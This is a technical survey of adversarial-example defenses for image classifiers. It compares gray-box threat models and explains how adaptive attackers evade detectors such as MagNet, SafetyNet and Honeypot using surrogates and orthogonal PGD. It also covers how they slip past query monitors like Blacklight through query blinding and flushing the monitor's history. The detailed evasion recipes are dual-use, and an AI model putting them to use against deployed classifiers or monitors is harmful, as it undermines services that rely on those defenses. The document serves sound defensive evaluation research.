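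| Zhao and colleagues, gray-box | Yes | Yes | No | Not in the detection tests |
| Liu and colleagues, gray-box | Yes | No | No | No |
| SHIELD's original study, gray-box | Architecture only | No | No | No |
| Cornelius and colleagues, gray-box without weights | Architecture only | Yes, except the training method | Settings only | Yes |
| Räber and colleagues, gray-box | Yes | Yes | Can run the defense, without gradients | Yes |
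| Dubey and colleagues, gray-box as defined | No | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |
| Dubey and colleagues, gray-box as tested | Yes | No | No | No |

Suppose a company adds a detector with secret weights to a public classifier. The detector catches 95% of images from attackers who ignore it. If attackers train their own copy of the detector and optimize against both the classifier and the copy, the rate falls to 40%. If they can also run the company's real detector in private as often as they like, it falls to 10%.

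The company can truthfully report that it stops 95% of gray-box attacks if it uses the *DAFAR* definition, 40% if it uses *MagNet*'s, and 10% if it uses *Keep It Real*'s. SHIELD's original definition could make the detector look even better, because the attacker it describes doesn't have the classifier's weights either. Many attacks would therefore fail even without a detector, and the company might credit the detector for those failures.

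### Kerckhoffs's principle

In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military system should remain secure even if the enemy captures it. *The Taboo Trap* (2018) states the principle as a requirement that the system stay secure if everything about it except the value of a key becomes public. A design is likely to leak because many people build and use it, and replacing it is expensive, whereas a key is small and its owner can change it.

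Carlini and colleagues apply this to machine learning and say that a defender cannot reasonably expect to keep the defense algorithm secret. They allow a small secret if the defender can easily replace it and an attacker cannot extract it by querying the system. Fresh randomness for each input meets both conditions, but a fixed random vector added to the network's output fails the second, because an attacker can recover it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one.

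An adaptive attacker has nothing to guess when a defense's rule is public and uses no secret. *ML-Assisted Power Side-Channel Attacks on ML Accelerators in Shared FPGAs* (2026) tested such a defense against attackers who train models on a chip's power consumption. When the attacker applied the same rule to the training data and retrained, one attack model's accuracy rose from 45.5% to 56.5%. The paper calls the defense obfuscation and does not claim that it is secure against adaptive attackers.

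Meng took the idea of a key from cryptography. MagNet's defender trains many autoencoders and picks one at random as the key, and the attacker doesn't know which. A good cipher is secure because an attacker has no better method than trying every key. But an attacker can evade a detector without finding the key, by using a perturbation that works under many keys. If an altered image gets past the detector under 40% of the keys, it has a 40% chance of succeeding on the first try, however many keys there are.

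Trained weights may therefore make a poor key. A defender can replace them by retraining, but a new detector trained in the same way may miss the same images. Meng recognized this problem and added a term to the training objective that makes the autoencoders differ more from one another. Increasing that term's coefficient makes them more diverse but worse at reproducing images.

How often the key changes also matters. Meng suggests that MagNet could pick a new autoencoder for each session or even for each input. If it picks one for every input, an attacker whose image passes under 40% of keys can submit that image three times and have a 78% chance of at least one success. If the key stays fixed, a failed image will keep failing, but the attacker can use the system's outputs to improve the next one.

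Using different keys in different systems limits how many of them one attack can fool. *Sitatapatra* (2019), which builds keys into the classifier itself, concedes that someone with access to one protected system can observe its inputs and outputs and construct adversarial examples for it, but those examples should fail on systems with other keys. The paper also notes that giving every unit its own key would be impractical for mass-market products that cost a few dollars.

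### The case for assuming less

Defenders have reasons to study weaker attackers. Dubey and colleagues argue that real attackers usually know something about a model, but not everything. Cornelius and colleagues note that an attacker with full access to a defense may already control the whole system. Taran and colleagues argue that no algorithm is secure without a secret, and that defenses against white-box attacks are therefore unlikely to have much practical use.

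Meng argues that a white-box attacker can treat the classifier and its defense as one larger classifier and attack that. To resist, this larger classifier would have to agree with human judgment on almost every unnatural input, and nobody knows how to build such a classifier. Meng therefore tries to make adversarial examples hard to find, which requires that the attacker not know everything about the classifier and its defense.

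*The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) argues for transparency but concedes that hiding how a well-built system works may make its weaknesses harder to find, since attackers first have to figure out the design.

These are good reasons for testing attackers who lack a key or trained weights, but not for assuming that an attacker is unaware of the defense. Liu and colleagues cite commercial confidentiality and product packaging, which might well protect the weights. But anyone can read their description of the detector, and an attacker whose image the system rejects can guess that it uses one.

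Carlini and colleagues see no justification for studying unaware attackers as a threat model and treat resistance to them as a bare minimum. Wagner and Carlini included such attackers in their 2017 study only to show that some detectors failed even against them, and they later regretted not making that purpose clear. A detector that stops only standard attacks may still be useful against people who download an attack and run it unchanged, as long as its designers claim no more than that.

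A white-box test is informative even if no real attacker will ever have the model's parameters. *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!* (2017), a study of Android malware detection, considers an attacker with that knowledge unlikely but uses the case as an upper bound on the damage an attacker could do.

### What a gray-box claim must state

Carlini and colleagues ask defenders to specify the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. For a detector, an adequate claim might look like this invented one:

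The attackers wanted any wrong label and could change each value by up to 8/255. They knew the classifier's weights and the detector's architecture, training method and threshold, but not the detector's weights or random seed. They had training data similar to the original set, but not the set itself. Each attacker could submit 100 images and see whether the system rejected them. They trained ten copies of the detector and optimized every image to fool the classifier and all ten copies. Without the detector, the attack fooled the classifier every time. With the detector at a false positive rate of 5%, the system accepted and misclassified 30% of the attacked images. Attackers who had the detector's weights raised that to 96%.

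The last two sentences report controls. The result without the detector shows that the attack works and that the attackers didn't fail because they didn't know the classifier. The result with known weights shows how much of the protection depends on keeping the weights secret. *Learning to Verify* (2026) likewise recommends that researchers attack each detector directly and report how well the attack worked, so that readers don't mistake a weak attack for a strong detector.

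Carlini and Wagner consider the limited-knowledge test worth running only if the unaware attack fails and the white-box attack succeeds. If the unaware attack works, the attacker doesn't need to adapt it. If the white-box attack fails, they reason, an attacker who knows less will fail too. That is true of the best possible attacks, but researchers can only test the attacks they have. A defense with misleading gradients can stop a white-box attack and still fail against images made using a copy of the model. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend also trying transfer attacks, from a copy as similar as possible to the defended model, and checking that they succeed less often than white-box ones.

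*Baiting AI* (2026), a study of attacks on industrial control systems, describes its attacker in almost this much detail. The gray-box attacker knows which families of detector are in use and how they typically preprocess data, but not their weights, training data or thresholds. The attacker has records from a related plant, sees at most one unreliable alert signal per second, and in the main tests can delay up to three signals in each control cycle.

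Precise limits also let other researchers test a claim fairly. Carlini and colleagues say that if a paper claims robustness up to an L2 distortion of 1.5, an attack has to stay below that limit to count as breaking the defense. If a paper claims only robustness to "gray-box attacks", a critic who trains a copy of the detector and gets past the original cannot tell whether the result contradicts the paper.

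## How adaptive attackers evade a detector, with and without its parameters

An attacker who has a detector's parameters can compute gradients through it, just as they can through the classifier. This full-knowledge attack is the baseline for judging how much keeping the parameters secret helps the defender.

### Fooling the classifier and the detector together

Without a detector, an attacker who wants a chosen wrong label $t$ minimizes a loss $L$ that falls as the classifier moves toward $t$. A detector adds a second condition. Let $g$ be the detector's score minus its threshold, so that the detector accepts any image for which $g$ is below zero. The standard attack adds the two into a joint loss:

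$$\min_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\ L(x+\delta,t)+\lambda\,g(x+\delta).$$

The constant $\lambda$ sets how heavily the search weighs the detector against the classifier, and a good value can be hard to find. Carlini and Wagner had this problem in their 2017 study of ten detectors, when they attacked one based on dropout, which switches off random units in a network. The detector runs the classifier about 30 times with different units off and flags the image if the predictions vary too much. Their first attack treated "adversarial" as an extra class whose score rose with this variation, but the detector still caught 60% of the images. The variation depends on the network's probabilities, which change by several orders of magnitude, so no single weighting worked well.

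They then left the detector's score out of the loss. They fixed several versions of the network, each with different units turned off, and searched for an image that all of them gave the same wrong label. When these versions agree, the network's random predictions also vary little, and this attack succeeded 98% of the time. Judged by the first attack alone, the detector would have seemed to catch most adaptive white-box attacks.

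A joint loss can also waste the perturbation budget. Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021) called this perturbation waste in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*. Suppose the search has pushed the detector's score far below the threshold while the classifier still gives the right label. Lowering the score further achieves nothing, but it still reduces the joint loss. A smaller $\lambda$ might fix this, but a value that works late in the search may not work at the start.

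An ordinary fixed-budget attack has only one difficult condition to meet, misclassification, so it makes that the objective and enforces the L-infinity budget by clipping each value. An attacker who must also evade a detector has two difficult conditions, and must weigh them against each other to include both in the objective.

Bryniarski and colleagues' simpler solution, selective gradient descent, works on one condition at a time. If the classifier doesn't yet give the label $t$, the attack takes a step that lowers $L$, regardless of the effect on the detector. If the classifier already gives $t$, the step lowers $g$ instead, regardless of the effect on the classifier.

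The two kinds of step can undo each other, though, because the change that best fools the classifier often makes the image look more suspicious. Orthogonal projected gradient descent removes the part of each step that affects the other condition. While the label is still wrong for the attacker's purpose, it moves in the direction

$$-\left(\nabla L-\frac{\nabla L\cdot\nabla g}{\|\nabla g\|^2}\,\nabla g\right),$$

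which is perpendicular to $\nabla g$. A small enough step in this direction lowers the classifier's loss and leaves the detector's score almost unchanged. Once the classifier gives $t$, the two gradients swap roles.

This slows progress toward misclassification, but often not by much. Yun and colleagues measured a median cosine of −0.76 between the direction that fools the classifier and the direction that lowers their recovery score. At that cosine, a perpendicular step makes $\sqrt{1-0.76^2}$, or 65%, as much progress as a direct step of the same length. It would make no progress only if the two directions were exactly opposite.

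Bryniarski and colleagues attacked four detectors that nobody had broken. The table shows how often an attack both produced a randomly chosen wrong label and got past the detector, with the detector set to a 5% false positive rate. The designers' figures come from their own tests. The last two columns use the better of the two new methods.

| Detector | What it looks for | Best attack by its designers | New attack, budget 0.01 | New attack, budget 8/255 |
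|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypot | Traces of planted patterns | 2% | 100% | 100% |
| Dense Layer Analysis | Unusual activations inside the classifier | at most 13% | 83% | 100% |
| Sensitivity Inconsistency | Disagreement with a second, transformed classifier | at most 9% | 93% | 100% |
| Steganalysis features | Unusual differences between neighboring pixels | 3% | 99% | 100% |

The Honeypot defense trains the classifier to respond strongly to small planted patterns, so that an attack following the gradient moves toward them and leaves a recognizable trace in the network's activations. It detected one-step attacks almost perfectly (AUC 0.994). The orthogonal attack succeeded every time with perturbations limited to 0.01, about a third of the usual 8/255. It still succeeded 93% of the time when the defender lowered the threshold until the detector flagged half of all natural images.

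The smaller budget helped one of the detectors, Dense Layer Analysis. At 0.01, the orthogonal method reached only 37% against it and the selective method 83%, while both reached 100% at 8/255. So neither method is always better, and Bryniarski and colleagues warned against applying theirs to a new defense without studying how it works.

The attacks took a few minutes on CIFAR-10 and a few hours on ImageNet, using one graphics processor. The ImageNet result covers only the smaller of the two feature sets that Liu and colleagues took from steganalysis. Bryniarski and colleagues rewrote that set's counting step to give it a gradient and replaced the original ensemble of classifiers with a small neural network. They did not attack the larger set, which has 34,671 features, but they expected it to add little.

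### MagNet's secret autoencoders

The detectors in MagNet, the defense Meng proposed in 2017, reject an image that an autoencoder reproduces badly. On CIFAR-10, they also reject an image whose class probabilities change too much after reconstruction. MagNet's reformer then passes an autoencoder's reconstruction of every accepted image to the classifier in place of the original.

MagNet's detectors are meant for large distortions, which an autoencoder can't reproduce well, and its reformer is meant for small ones, which reconstruction tends to remove. Meng tested MagNet on CIFAR-10 using Carlini and Wagner's attack, with an attacker unaware of the defense. As the attack's confidence margin $\kappa$ increased, the reformer became less effective and the detectors more so. Protection dipped at intermediate margins, where the perturbation was too large for the reformer to remove and too small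 for the detectors to catch, but accuracy stayed above 80%.

The reformer offered no protection against an attacker who had its parameters. Meng therefore trained eight autoencoders for CIFAR-10, with a penalty for similarity between them, and had MagNet pick one at random as the reformer. Accuracy was 0% or 0.1% when MagNet picked the autoencoder the attacker had targeted, and between 90% and 94% when it picked a different one. With a random choice, accuracy averaged about 81%, the basis for Meng's claim that secrecy raised it from 0 to 80%.

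The 81% arises because the attacker targets the wrong autoencoder seven times out of eight, and seven-eighths of 92.5% is 81%. The test also favored the defense. Each attack targeted one autoencoder, although the attacker could have targeted all eight, and used $\kappa=0$, which leaves an image barely misclassified. Meng also removed the detectors, because the published version of Carlini and Wagner's attack could handle only one network, and argued that a high $\kappa$ would be unfair without the detectors.

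The reply came the same year from Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*. They extended the attack to several networks at once:

1. Train 32 autoencoders to serve as surrogate reformers and detectors. The defender uses 16 others that the attacker never sees.
2. Set each surrogate detector to flag 1% of natural images. The real detectors flag only 0.1%, so an image that passes the stricter surrogates has some room to spare.
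3. Search for the smallest change that gets past all the surrogates.
4. Submit the result to the real MagNet.

The search in step 3 minimizes

$$\|x'-x\|_2^2+c\sum_j \ell\left(R_j(x')\right)+d\sum_j\max\left(D_j(x')-\tau_j,\,0\right),$$

where $R_j$ is a surrogate reformer, $D_j(x')$ a surrogate detector's score and $\tau_j$ its threshold. The function $\ell$ is the misclassification term from their original attack, with $\kappa=1$. Each detector term is zero once that surrogate accepts the image, so the search gains nothing by pushing the score lower. A binary search chooses $c$ and $d$ together.

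The attack, which aimed for a randomly chosen wrong label, fooled the real MagNet 99% of the time on MNIST and 100% on CIFAR-10. Compared with attacks on the unprotected classifier, the average L2 distortion rose from 1.64 to 2.25 on MNIST and from 0.30 to 0.45 on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 increase is equivalent to changing every pixel value by about 2 brightness steps out of 255 instead of 1.4.

These increases of 37% and 50% include both the distortion needed to evade MagNet and any added because the attacker lacked its parameters. Carlini and Wagner did not report the distortion for an attacker who had the parameters, so we can't separate the two effects. They also did not tune the number of surrogates or the margin, and expected that doing so would lower the distortion. MagNet might have stopped many attackers limited to a distortion of 0.30, but an attacker who can use 0.30 can usually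 use 0.45.

They also attacked APE-GAN, a defense that cleans images with a different kind of network, and this time the attacker had full knowledge of the defense. The attack always succeeded, and distortion rose from 2.04 to 2.17 on MNIST and from 0.43 to 0.72 on CIFAR-10. The attack found changes that the cleaning network made worse, so the cleaned images were about a third farther from the originals than the adversarial images were.

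### The extra distortion that ten detectors required

In their study of ten detectors, Carlini and Wagner tested attackers with and without the detector's parameters. To simulate an attacker without them, they usually split the training data in half, trained one detector on each half, and attacked one to see whether the resulting images fooled the other. When the classifier and detector were separate networks, this attacker was still given the classifier.

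The table lists the six detectors with the clearest results. The distortions are average L2 values for attacks aimed at a chosen wrong label. The attack with full knowledge succeeded every time or almost every time.

| Detector and dataset | No detector | Full knowledge | Increase | Without the detector's parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra "adversarial" class, MNIST | 2.05 | 2.26 | 10% | 98% success at 5.3, against 98% at 5.1 with no detector |
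| Separate detection network, MNIST | 2.05 | 2.31 | 13% | Same as the extra class |
| Network that reads internal features, CIFAR-10 | 0.169 | 0.227 | 34% | 84% success; 98% with 28% more distortion (both on MNIST) |
| Similarity to training images, MNIST | 2.05 | 3.81 | 86% | Succeeds at the same distortion |
| Dropout, MNIST | 2.05 | 3.68 | 80% | 90% success; 98% at 4.23 |
| Blurring, MNIST | 2.05 | 2.05 | none | Not tested |

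Keeping the detector's parameters secret added little protection in these tests. To reach a 98% success rate against the dropout detector, an attacker without the parameters needed 15% more distortion than an attacker who had them. The difference was 28% for the detector that uses internal features and zero for the one that measures similarity to training images.

Distortion rises much more for the extra class, from 2.26 to 5.3, but this defense builds the detector into the classifier, so the attacker lacked the parameters of both. Attacking an unprotected classifier without its parameters already took a distortion of 5.1, so keeping the classifier secret would have given almost the same protection without a detector.

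An attacker who knows that a defense blurs its inputs can evade it with less distortion than one who doesn't. The blur replaces each pixel with the average of its 3×3 neighborhood before classification. It restored the label of 80% of barely adversarial digits, and an unaware attacker who raised $\kappa$ to compensate needed three times the distortion. But blurring is equivalent to an extra layer at the front of the network, so an attacker who includes that layer when computing gradients needs no additional distortion.

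Another detector used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which images vary most and least, and flagged images that changed in the directions of least variation. This worked on MNIST because those directions consisted mostly of border pixels, which are nearly always black in natural digits. The last 74 of 784 directions accounted for less than $10^{-30}$ of the variation, so even a tiny change there stood out. An attacker can avoid changing the image in those directions. On CIFAR-10, the same test found no difference between natural and adversarial images.

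Most of the defenses that did well on MNIST did worse on CIFAR-10. The detector that measures similarity to training images required the most distortion on MNIST, but on CIFAR-10 it scored the adversarial image as more natural than the original 80% of the time. Dropout was the exception, raising the distortion on CIFAR-10 about fivefold, to 1.1. Carlini and Wagner considered it the only defense they had not completely broken, but they still judged that distortion, about five brightness steps per value, imperceptible. The MNIST distortions of 3.7 and 3.8 were close to what people notice.

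Training a detector on adversarial examples did not protect it from adaptive attacks. The extra class and the separate detection network were both trained on attacks against the unprotected classifier. They caught about 98% of new attacks of that kind on MNIST, but neither was trained on images made to evade it. A defender could attack the detector throughout training, as adversarial training does for classifiers. However, by Tramèr's reduction, a detector that withstood every attack within a budget would imply a classifier robust at half that budget.

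### Why a copy is usually close enough

Two detectors trained in the same way have different parameters, but they often accept similar inputs because they learn the same task from similar images. In an extreme case, the attacker built their own version of the detector that measures similarity to training images, using only 5% of the training data while the defender used the other 95%. The attack needed no more distortion than it did with full knowledge of the defender's detector.

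Training many copies of the detector reduces the risk that an image exploits a quirk of one of them, because the copies are a sample of the detectors that the defender's training could have produced. The attacker can also set some copies aside to test the finished image. An image that could pass only 90% of possible detectors would have a $0.9^{30}$, or about 4%, chance of passing 30 such copies. An attacker whose image passes all 30 therefore has good reason to expect it to pass the real detector. The test takes extra training time but no queries, and it works only if the copies resemble the defender's detector.

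Copies achieved less against SHIELD, which classifies compressed images with four networks. It divides an image into blocks, compresses each block at a JPEG quality level chosen at random from four, and combines the networks' votes. It does not reject inputs, so only its label matters. Cornelius and colleagues attacked it on 1,000 ImageNet photographs with an L-infinity limit of 16/255, aiming for the label to which the attacked model assigned the lowest probability.

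| What the attacker used | Chosen label produced | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | – | 63.3% |
| An ordinary network, ignoring the defense | 0% | 38.1% |
| One copy trained by the attacker | 0% | 30.3% |
| Four copies trained by the attacker | 0% | 21.4% |
| SHIELD's own four networks | 64.3% | 1.7% |

Without SHIELD's parameters, an attacker who needed a particular label failed, but one who needed only a wrong label did much better. Using four copies cut accuracy by two-thirds, even though the attack aimed for a specific label and caused other errors only as a side effect. Cornelius and colleagues illustrated the difference with a login system, where impersonating a specific user requires a chosen label, but being mistaken for any authorized user may be enough to get in.

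The copies also differed from SHIELD's networks because the attacker trained them from scratch, while SHIELD's designers had retrained all four of theirs from a single existing network. Attacks built on copies made the same way might have transferred better. The attack took only 20 steps, and Cornelius and colleagues expected stronger transfer methods to do more damage.

SHIELD's networks resembled one another because they shared an origin. The average cosine similarity between two networks' parameters was 0.64, compared with 0.42 for networks trained from scratch. An attacker with just one of the four networks could reduce the whole system's accuracy to 20.3%. When Cornelius and colleagues replaced them with networks trained from scratch, the white-box attack produced the attacker's chosen label on 48.9% of images instead of 64.3%, but accuracy under attack was still only 2.2%.

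They found that a mistake in SHIELD's code contributed significantly to its reported robustness. The code cropped every image before classifying it, and the original attacks had not accounted for this. When an attack fails because of a detail like this, the failure is little evidence that the defense would stop an attacker who knows about it.

### Fresh randomness

When a defense makes a new random choice for every input, even an attacker who has all the trained parameters doesn't know which version they will face. They have to find a perturbation that works for most versions, as a gray-box attacker does. Carlini and Wagner used this to explain the dropout detector's relative success. A gray-box attacker needed only 15% more distortion than a white-box one, but they did not count this against dropout, because they thought the randomness had made the white-box attack almost as hard as the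 gray-box one. On CIFAR-10, examples that transferred between models needed about four times the distortion of ordinary ones, close to the fivefold increase that dropout imposed.

Randomness therefore helps a defender most when adversarial examples transfer badly between versions. The attacker handled SHIELD's random compression by averaging the logits over all four compression levels and all four networks, then attacking the average.

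An attacker facing a randomized defense must also choose how reliably an image has to fool it. In *Stochastic Substitute Training*, Hashemi, Cusack and Keller (2018) attacked an MNIST defense that blacks out a random half of the pixels on each run. Their attack needed an average L2 distortion of 2.13 to fool the defense in more than 50 of 100 runs, and 2.96, or 39% more, when they raised the requirement to 90 runs. The defense's designers had reported that it resisted 71% of attacks with an L-infinity budget of 0.25. With the same budget, Hashemi and colleagues fooled it on 94 of 100 digits under the 50-run requirement and 75 under the 90-run requirement.

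### Copying a detector by querying it

An attacker who doesn't know how the defender trained a detector can still copy its behavior by querying it. Hashemi and colleagues studied an attacker who can see the classifier's logits and the detector's output but has neither network's parameters. The attack works as follows:

1. Make several copies of the images to attack, add a different level of random noise to each copy, and submit them all.
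2. Train a surrogate to reproduce the logits that come back, and another to reproduce the detector's output.
3. Attack the surrogates with Carlini and Wagner's loss, and check each candidate against the real system.
4. Keep the least distorted image that works. If none does, repeat with a higher confidence margin.

By training on noisy copies of each image, the surrogate learns how the logits change around it. In a test on an undefended MNIST network, the average distortion was 1.57 when the surrogate was trained on noisy copies and 3.10 when it was trained on clean images. An attacker with the network's parameters needed 1.25.

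SafetyNet is a detector that gives an attacker no usable gradient. It rounds the classifier's internal activations to a few levels and passes them to a second model, which classifies the pattern as natural or not. It also rejects any image whose second most likely class has more than a quarter of the top class's probability. The attacker trained a surrogate of the detector on raw pixels, without knowing which activations the detector uses. Of 100 perturbed MNIST digits, 98 fooled the classifier and passed both tests, with an average distortion of 3.37.

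This attack needs far more access than the one on MagNet, which used no queries to the real system. The training set had about 70,000 noisy images, and step 3 could add as many as 900 queries per digit. The attacker also needed the logits, which many services don't return. SafetyNet's code was not public, so Hashemi and colleagues attacked their own implementation of it.

Queries didn't always help. Defense-GAN replaces each image with the closest one that an image generator can produce, and rejects the input if the two differ too much. It maps many noisy versions of a digit to nearly the same image, so the returned logits hardly vary and the surrogate has little to learn from. The query-trained attack succeeded on 12 of 15 digits, with an average distortion of 4.00.

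Hashemi and colleagues then trained an ordinary classifier on noisy digits with their normal labels, without using Defense-GAN, and attacked that classifier. They still checked each candidate against the real system, and required it to succeed three times in a row because the defense is partly random. This worked on all 100 digits tested, with an average distortion of 3.23. They had set the rejection threshold so high that no correctly classified natural digit exceeded it. A lower threshold would have caught some of the attacks but also rejected some natural digits.

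### When a surrogate beats the real gradients

Most of these results come from small images and from defenses published between 2016 and 2021. *Keep It Real* (2025) tested newer compression defenses on full-size ImageNet photographs. None of these defenses rejects inputs, makes random choices or uses a secret key. Its results therefore don't measure the effect of secrecy or randomness, but they show when an attacker needs the defense's real gradients.

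Räber and colleagues compared a white-box attack with their gray-box attack, which takes its gradients from a surrogate. The table shows the classifier's accuracy after ten steps at a budget of 4/255.

| Compression method | No attack | Defense's own gradients | Surrogate's gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperprior | 78.7% | 78.8% | 1.0% |
| JPEG | 70.3% | 8.7% | 5.2% |
| HiFiC | 61.5% | 11.8% | 24.0% |
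| CRDR, realistic setting | 61.7% | 35.9% | 47.6% |

The white-box attack on Hyperprior did no damage, but the surrogate attack broke the defense almost completely. The white-box attack failed because Hyperprior's gradients contained almost no useful information. When Räber and colleagues replaced them with random noise, the attack's results hardly changed. Testing with only white-box attacks would have made the weakest defense in the table look like the strongest.

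Attacks on HiFiC and CRDR worked better with the real gradients than with the surrogate's. Both methods fill in plausible detail, such as leaf texture, that compression has removed. Räber and colleagues argue that this realism makes a defense hard to attack because the new detail covers the perturbation while the image still looks natural to the classifier. CRDR kept 12 more points of accuracy against an attacker limited to the surrogate than against a white-box attacker, so withholding the gradients gave some protection.

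CRDR's 35.9% accuracy depends heavily on the attack being short. On a sample of 5,000 images, accuracy at 4/255 fell from 36% after ten steps to 19% after 400, and at 8/255 it fell to 6%. The defense also lowers accuracy on ordinary photographs, where CRDR scored 61.7% and Hyperprior 78.7%. Adding CRDR to classifiers that were already robust made all of them less accurate.

### A detection service tested in 2026

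A company that buys a commercial image-recognition service usually can't see the model's parameters or training data, which also makes attacks harder to defend against. *Constructive Noise Defeats Adversarial Noise*, by Shen, Bi and colleagues (NDSS security conference, February 2026), presents Falcon, a detector for this situation that uses only the labels and confidence scores the service returns.

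Like feature squeezing, Falcon tests whether an image's label is stable, but it does so by adding noise chosen separately for each image. One part of the system places the noise outside the regions that matter most for classifying a natural image, and another sets its strength. In one example, any noise level between 0.10 and 2.40 changed the adversarial image's label but not the natural image's. Falcon takes about 0.2 seconds and two queries per image, while an earlier method based on random noise takes about four seconds and a thousand queries.

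Shen and colleagues tested the detector Falcon on services from Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Baidu, Tencent and Alibaba, using four attacks that don't require a service's parameters. Falcon caught about 80% of the adversarial images at a 5% false positive rate. It is one of the few detectors with results on commercial systems, but it missed about one adversarial image in five, which may be enough for an attacker who can keep trying.

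They also tested Falcon on four public datasets against three adaptive attacks by someone with full knowledge of it. They claim in the abstract that Falcon maintains its accuracy against such an attacker, but their detailed claim is weaker. Falcon still caught more than 50% of the attacks, so it may have missed nearly half, while the other detectors they tested failed almost completely.

Even this figure is uncertain. Falcon relies on adversarial images lying close to a decision boundary, which an attacker can avoid by accepting more distortion. Falcon's designers also devised the three adaptive attacks themselves, and a detector can do worse against other people's attacks. Yu and colleagues' detector caught about half of its designers' adaptive attacks but none of Tramèr and colleagues'.

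## How query monitoring turns low distortion into a risk of exposure

An attacker without gradients has to learn about a model by querying it, and the queries in one attack look alike. HopSkipJump, for example, sends many slightly different copies of one image in every round. A detector that checks one input at a time may pass all of these images, but a query monitor can compare them. Reducing the distortion takes more rounds, so an attacker who wants a smaller final distortion usually gives the monitor more chances to notice the attack.

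### A query monitor, step by step

Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, proposed what they believed was the first monitor for this purpose. They assumed a service that returns only labels and requires an account, which costs something to open because it needs a credit card or phone number. The monitor handles each query as follows:

1. **Fingerprint.** A small neural network turns the image into a list of 256 numbers. Its training rewards similar fingerprints for an image and a rotated, shifted or brightened copy, and different fingerprints for different images.
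2. **Comparison.** The monitor finds the 50 most similar queries in the account's stored history and averages their L2 distances from the new fingerprint.
3. **Threshold.** An average below the threshold counts as an attack. Chen and colleagues set the threshold so that 0.1% of CIFAR-10's training images would trigger it if someone submitted the whole set in random order.
4. **Sanction.** The service clears the stored history and cancels the account, either at once or after a random number of further queries. The delay makes it harder for the attacker to work out which query triggered the alarm.

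A slight rotation changes many pixel values while leaving the picture recognizably the same, so comparing raw pixels would be simpler but could miss similar images. Fingerprints also take up little space. A user who sent images nonstop at Google's rate limit would generate about 5.5 gigabytes of fingerprints in 100 hours.

Blacklight, which Li, Shan and colleagues published in 2022, looks for exact matches between parts of images. According to *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (Lee, Fang and Chang, 2026), it rounds pixel values coarsely, slides a fixed-length window across the image, and hashes each window's contents. A hash is a short code that changes completely if anything in the window changes. Coarse rounding removes most small perturbations, so two near-identical images share many hashes. Blacklight keeps a random selection of hashes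 from each image and compares them with those from all users' past queries. If too many match, it treats the query as part of an attack. Opening a new account therefore doesn't stop an attacker's new queries from being compared with their old ones, whereas it does with Chen and colleagues' monitor.

A shared history could cause false alarms when different users submit similar pictures. In *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) ran Blacklight on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, 117,577 photographs of landmarks and 4,890 voice commands, and it raised no false alarms. But when Lee and colleagues gave Blacklight sequences of stills from a fixed camera, it raised an alarm on all 100 sequences with its CIFAR-10 settings and on 96 of 100 with its ImageNet settings. Similarity monitoring therefore suits a photo service better than a service that analyzes security camera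 footage.

### From queries to accounts and money

Chen and colleagues first tested their monitor on attackers who ignored it. The attacks had to produce a randomly chosen wrong label with an L-infinity distortion of at most 0.05. The Boundary Attack needed an average of 14,720 queries and triggered 288 detections. NES, which estimates gradients from random samples around an image, needed 325,200 queries and triggered 6,377.

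Both results come to one detection every 51 queries. The monitor cannot detect an attack any faster, because it needs 50 earlier queries for comparison and clears its history after every detection. An undisguised attack therefore uses up roughly one account for every 51 queries.

The table below applies this rate to the distortions that HopSkipJump reached on CIFAR-10 when any wrong label counted as a success. It assumes that the monitor would catch HopSkipJump as quickly as the other two attacks, and it uses an invented price of $2 for each replacement account.

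| Queries | Median L2 distortion | Detections | Cost of replacement accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.56 | 19 | $38 |
| 5,000 | 0.21 | 98 | $196 |
| 20,000 | 0.13 | 392 | $784 |

Reducing the distortion to about a quarter takes 20 times as much work. Most attackers would have little reason to do this, because a distortion of 0.56 is already equivalent to changing each value by less than three brightness steps out of 255.

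An attacker could also try to complete the attack with a single account. Chen and colleagues imagined one who knows exactly which query would trigger the next detection and, just before sending it, submits enough unrelated pictures to push the earlier queries out of the monitor's memory. Their most effective attack triggered 97 detections. If the monitor stores 10,000 queries, avoiding all 97 takes about 970,000 extra queries, which would have cost about $1,500 at Google's 2019 prices. Without the monitor, the attack cost about $20. If the monitor instead deletes each query after 100 hours, the attacker has to wait 97 times, which takes more than a year.

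This risk of exposure applies only to an attacker who refines a particular image by querying the service. It doesn't affect one who works on a surrogate model, or one who submits unrelated photographs until the service misclassifies one. Chen and colleagues' classifier was 92% accurate, so finding such an error would take about 13 tries on average.

### Disguising the queries

The perturbation budget limits only the distortion of the final example. To disguise the queries used to find that example, an attacker can rotate, darken or partly replace each image before submitting it, as long as the model's output still gives useful information about the undisguised image. These changes can distort each query heavily without adding any distortion to the final example.

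Chen and colleagues call this query blinding. They tested eight random transformations with NES, adding an average L2 distortion of 2.32 to each query. They then retested the three most successful transformations with an average distortion of 5.10. The query and detection counts below are averages over successful attacks.

| Disguise | Added distortion | Success rate | Queries | Detections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
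| Brightness | 2.32 | 55% | 13,500 | 264 |
| Brightness | 5.10 | 43% | 24,500 | 481 |
| Scaling of pixel values | 2.32 | 27% | 12,600 | 246 |
| Scaling of pixel values | 5.10 | 42% | 25,700 | 504 |
| Contrast | 2.32 | 23% | 11,200 | 219 |
| Contrast | 5.10 | 37% | 19,100 | 375 |

The heavier disguises did not hide the attack any better, since the monitor still detected it about once every 51 queries. Chen and colleagues explain that the answers gave a less precise estimate of the gradient, so the attack needed more queries and triggered more detections. They also spaced NES's sample points farther apart in the heavier tests, so the disguise may not account for the whole increase.

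The result depends on the monitor's fingerprints. When Chen and colleagues replaced them with a plain L2 comparison of pixels, the heavier brightness disguise cut detections from 263 to 60. The network that computes the fingerprints was trained on these same eight transformations, so it was well suited to them.

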